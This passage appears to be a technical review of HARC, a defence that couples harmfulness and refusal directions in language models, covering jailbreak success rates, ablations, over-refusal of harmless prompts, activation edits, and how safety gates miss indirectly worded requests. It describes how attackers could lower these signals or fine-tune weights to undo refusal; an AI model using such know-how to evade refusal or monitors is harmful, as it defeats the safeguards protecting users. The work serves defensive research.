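A layer scores well if harmfulness and refusal are far apart in both the prompt and the reply, while each keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to reply. The code excludes the layers at either end of the network. It starts with the two highest-scoring layers and increases the number to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 training steps. The final layers were 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

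Fine-tuning changes the activations, so directions extracted beforehand go out of date. Every 200 steps, the code extracts fresh ones from the partly trained model and blends them in:

new direction = normalise(0.7 × old + 0.3 × fresh)

Each training step changes only the adapters and keeps the directions fixed. Twenty updates can leave little of the original direction, so "harmfulness" may mean something slightly different by the end of training.

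### Results

Chua and colleagues tested four jailbreak attacks with 100 prompts each. They also used two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, XSTest and CoCoNot, and five benchmarks of general knowledge, maths, coding, instruction-following and conversation. The harm figures below range from 0 to 1, and each cell shows the values before and after HARC.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
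|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| Code-based obfuscation | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Average over attacks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
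| XSTest refusals | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| CoCoNot refusals | 7.4% → 8.1% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 2.7% → 14.8% |
| Average capability | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 | 0.793 → 0.795 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

The average attack success rate fell 4.67-fold on the small Llama and 4.75-fold on the small Qwen. Chua and colleagues use that name for a rescaled average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, so a rate of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the attacks succeeded fully and the rest failed, or that every reply was vague and rated 2.

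The small models became safer without refusing more harmless prompts overall. The large models refused more harmless prompts on both tests, and Qwen 2.5 72B refused more than five times as many on CoCoNot. Code-based obfuscation remained the most effective attack on all four models.

The six baselines are the untouched model and five rival defences. Two of these defences had a lower harm average than HARC on the small Llama. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, averaged 0.067 but refused 48.8% of harmless XSTest prompts. RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations, averaged 0.078 but refused 87.8%. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful content, came closer to HARC's balance of low harm and few refusals of harmless prompts on Llama, with a harm average of 0.120 and 11.3% of XSTest prompts refused, but its harm average on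 Qwen was 0.509. Adding DPO after HARC lowered the harm average to 0.015 on Llama but raised it from 0.133 to 0.260 on Qwen.

Much of HARC's gain comes from ordinary refusal training. In the ablations below, Chua and colleagues added the loss terms in stages and averaged harm over three attacks, excluding nested fiction.

| Terms in the loss | Llama harm | Llama XSTest refusals | Qwen harm | Qwen XSTest refusals |
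|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Those two and prompt coupling | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Those two and reply coupling | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| All four | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Training with only refusal text and KL accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in harm on Llama and about half on Qwen. Adding the coupling losses roughly halves the remaining harm. Coupling at both positions doesn't reduce harm more than coupling at the better single position in either model, but it leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

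The ablations don't isolate the effect of coupling, because every variant with a coupling loss trains both signals. A model trained with only the refusal half, max(0, m − p(refusal)), might do just as well. If so, the benefit would come only from a stronger refusal signal, with no contribution from the harmfulness signal.

### Whether attackers could adapt

The threat model covers attackers who can only write prompts. Chua and colleagues used prompts from each attack's published collection, and they list the lack of attacks adapted to HARC as a limitation. Semantic rewriting normally refines its prompts using the target model's replies, so the version tested was weaker than the attack would be in use. The success figures don't include the persona prompts, which on Llama lowered only the refusal score.

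An attacker who can change the weights is outside the threat model, but Chua and colleagues tested one anyway. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC, whereas Circuit Breakers remained partly effective until about 400.

### How the activations changed

Training raised the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the trained layers and the layers after them, but hardly changed it in the earlier layers. The losses don't require this rise, because two orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 0.71 with the same activation, well above the margin of 0.5. The rise is therefore a side effect of how the model met the targets.

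In the prompt, the activations for persona prompts and rewritten requests moved to the region where those for plain harmful prompts lie and both scores are high. In the reply, the activations for all three now lie along a single diagonal ridge, so the two scores rise and fall together.

Code-based obfuscation stayed among the benign prompts. Chua and colleagues explain this by claiming that the coupling loss has almost no gradient when an activation is orthogonal to the directions. This is a mistake. The gradient of the cosine with respect to an activation h has length

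√(1 − cos²) / ‖h‖

which is *largest* when the cosine is zero. A more likely reason is that the training data contained few or no prompts of this kind, so the model never learned to treat them as harmful.

### When coupling helps and when it hurts

Chua and colleagues want the two signals to back each other up, while the coupled-failure argument warns that one push can lower aligned directions together. The running example can accommodate both. The original model refuses at a refusal score of 6 or more, and a plain harmful prompt scores 8, so an attacker has to lower the score by 2. Suppose that the prompt also scores 8 on harmfulness and that, after training, the model refuses if either score is at least 6. The attacker now has to lower both by 2. With ρ again standing for the cosine between the two scores' sensitivities to the input, the smallest change that does this is

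2 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

| Effect of training | Input change needed |
|---|---|
| None, so refusal alone decides | 2 |
| Either signal suffices, ρ = 0 | 2.8 |
| Either signal suffices, ρ = 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Either signal suffices, ρ = 1 | 2 |
| Both scores of the plain prompt rise to 11, ρ = 1 | 5 |

Unless ρ is negative, the backup here increases the input change an attacker needs by at most about 40%, and this gain disappears as the two signals merge. A larger margin adds more, even if the signals have become one, but only if the scores don't also become more sensitive to the input. If the same input change now moved the scores twice as far, the attacker would need a change of 2.5 instead of 5.

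Margin is a more plausible explanation of HARC's results than backup, given the rise in cosine and the ridge in the reply, although that cosine isn't ρ.

Coupling makes the model easier to attack if refusal comes to depend on both signals. Suppose the trained model refuses when the average of the two scores is at least 6. If an attacker rewords a request so that the harmfulness score falls to 1 and the refusal score stays at 8, the average is 4.5 and the model answers. The model would have refused if only the refusal score had counted, so training would have given the attacker a second way to avoid refusal, by lowering the harmfulness score.

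Harmfulness probably has some influence on refusal before any such training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports causal evidence from one model that the decision to refuse depends on a narrow representation of harm. It also found that GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, can be persuaded not to refuse even when it detects harm.

### An experiment to tell the cases apart

An experimenter could settle this by editing the trained model's activations on plain harmful prompts, lowering each score separately and then both together. Each edit would apply at every layer so that later layers can't restore the score.

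| Score lowered | Either signal suffices | Refusal needs both | Refusal alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness only | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refusal only | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Both | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Lowering the scores by increasing amounts would also measure the margin, since a model with a larger margin keeps refusing under larger reductions. The original model and edits along random directions would serve as controls. The experimenter should then write jailbreaks against the trained model and record both scores for each. Chua and colleagues don't report any edits that lower the scores in the trained models.

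In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ran a similar test on a defence built on the opposite principle. They found a refusal direction, erased it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They then found another, erased both, and trained again, continuing for up to ten rounds so that refusal would no longer depend on any one direction.

On Llama 3 8B, three of the ten directions, each added alone to harmless prompts, cut the share of prompts answered to below 10%. Erasing all ten together raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round erased only the newest direction, the success rate rose from 0% to 97%. Adding directions one at a time can't show whether they are real backups, because the comparison model also had several that caused refusal when added. Erasing them together can show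 this, though here the training had prepared the model for that condition.

Jailbreaks still lowered the first five directions together, by 10% to 58%, but none of them to zero. The other five were barely active on any prompt. The protection may therefore come partly from margin here too. The average attack success rate across five models and six attacks was 1.6%. Coalson and Hong optimised three of the attacks against each defended model, which is a harder test than HARC has faced.

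### Whether a single refusal direction is a weakness

If coupling concentrates safety in fewer directions, an attacker with access to the activations could remove it more easily. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports such a concentration after a different kind of training, which disturbs the model's activations while it learns to refuse. After this training, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in Llama 2 7B's activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54%. When each model's own refusal direction was erased, the trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original model refused 20.4%. That gap is within the margin of error, but erasing the trained model's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other models.

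HARC's refusal text could add to the concentration. In a case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links easily erased refusal to training replies that all begin the same way. It also finds that varied openings can make refusal harder to erase. Varying the openings would be easy to try in HARC.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models so that a jailbreak produces the same activations as the plain request behind it, at the template tokens just before the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could only write prompts against each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly every time on the undefended models but almost never on three of the five defended ones.

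One direction still controls refusal in these models. On Qwen3 8B, adding it strongly made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the defended model answer most of them. A single direction can therefore control refusal even if prompts rarely influence it. This suggests that a shared direction alone doesn't show that a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, although Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers who use the model's gradients.

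### What coupling does to an external gate

A builder might add conditional steering to a model trained with HARC, using a gate that measures harmfulness. Suppose 100 jailbreaks all succeed against the original model, where half lower only the refusal score and the rest lower both the refusal and harmfulness scores. Suppose also that steering always works once the gate opens. The numbers after coupling are hypothetical.

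| Model behind the gate | Model refuses by itself | Gate opens | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Coupled, either signal suffices | 50 | the same 50 | 50 |
| Coupled, with more margin on both | 70 | the same 70 | 30 |
| Coupled, both fall together more often | 40 | the same 40 | 60 |

In all three coupled cases, the gate opens only on attacks that the model already refuses, so it adds nothing. Its miss rate on the attacks the model would answer without it rises from 50% to 100%, even in the case where fewer attacks get through. The miss rate measures the gate's contribution, but a builder deciding whether to couple the signals has to compare how many attacks get past both the model's own refusal and the gate.

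Gates can add little even without HARC. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness without changing their intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, and its harmfulness and refusal scores both fell as the wording softened. Karne set Latent Guard, the detector that reads harmfulness at the last instruction token, to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. It caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those that the model answered. Combining detectors helped little, since in 15 of the 21 pairs Karne tried, both detectors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

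Indirect wording therefore already lowers both signals together, and training them to move together could make an external gate even less useful. A gate could instead measure harmfulness with HARC's adapters switched off, which requires an extra pass through the model. The coupling would then not affect the gate's score, though a prompt could still lower both signals.

Karne had more success with a separate text classifier, fine-tuned on both harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness. Its detection rate for indirect requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 89% at the same false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. But it flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%.
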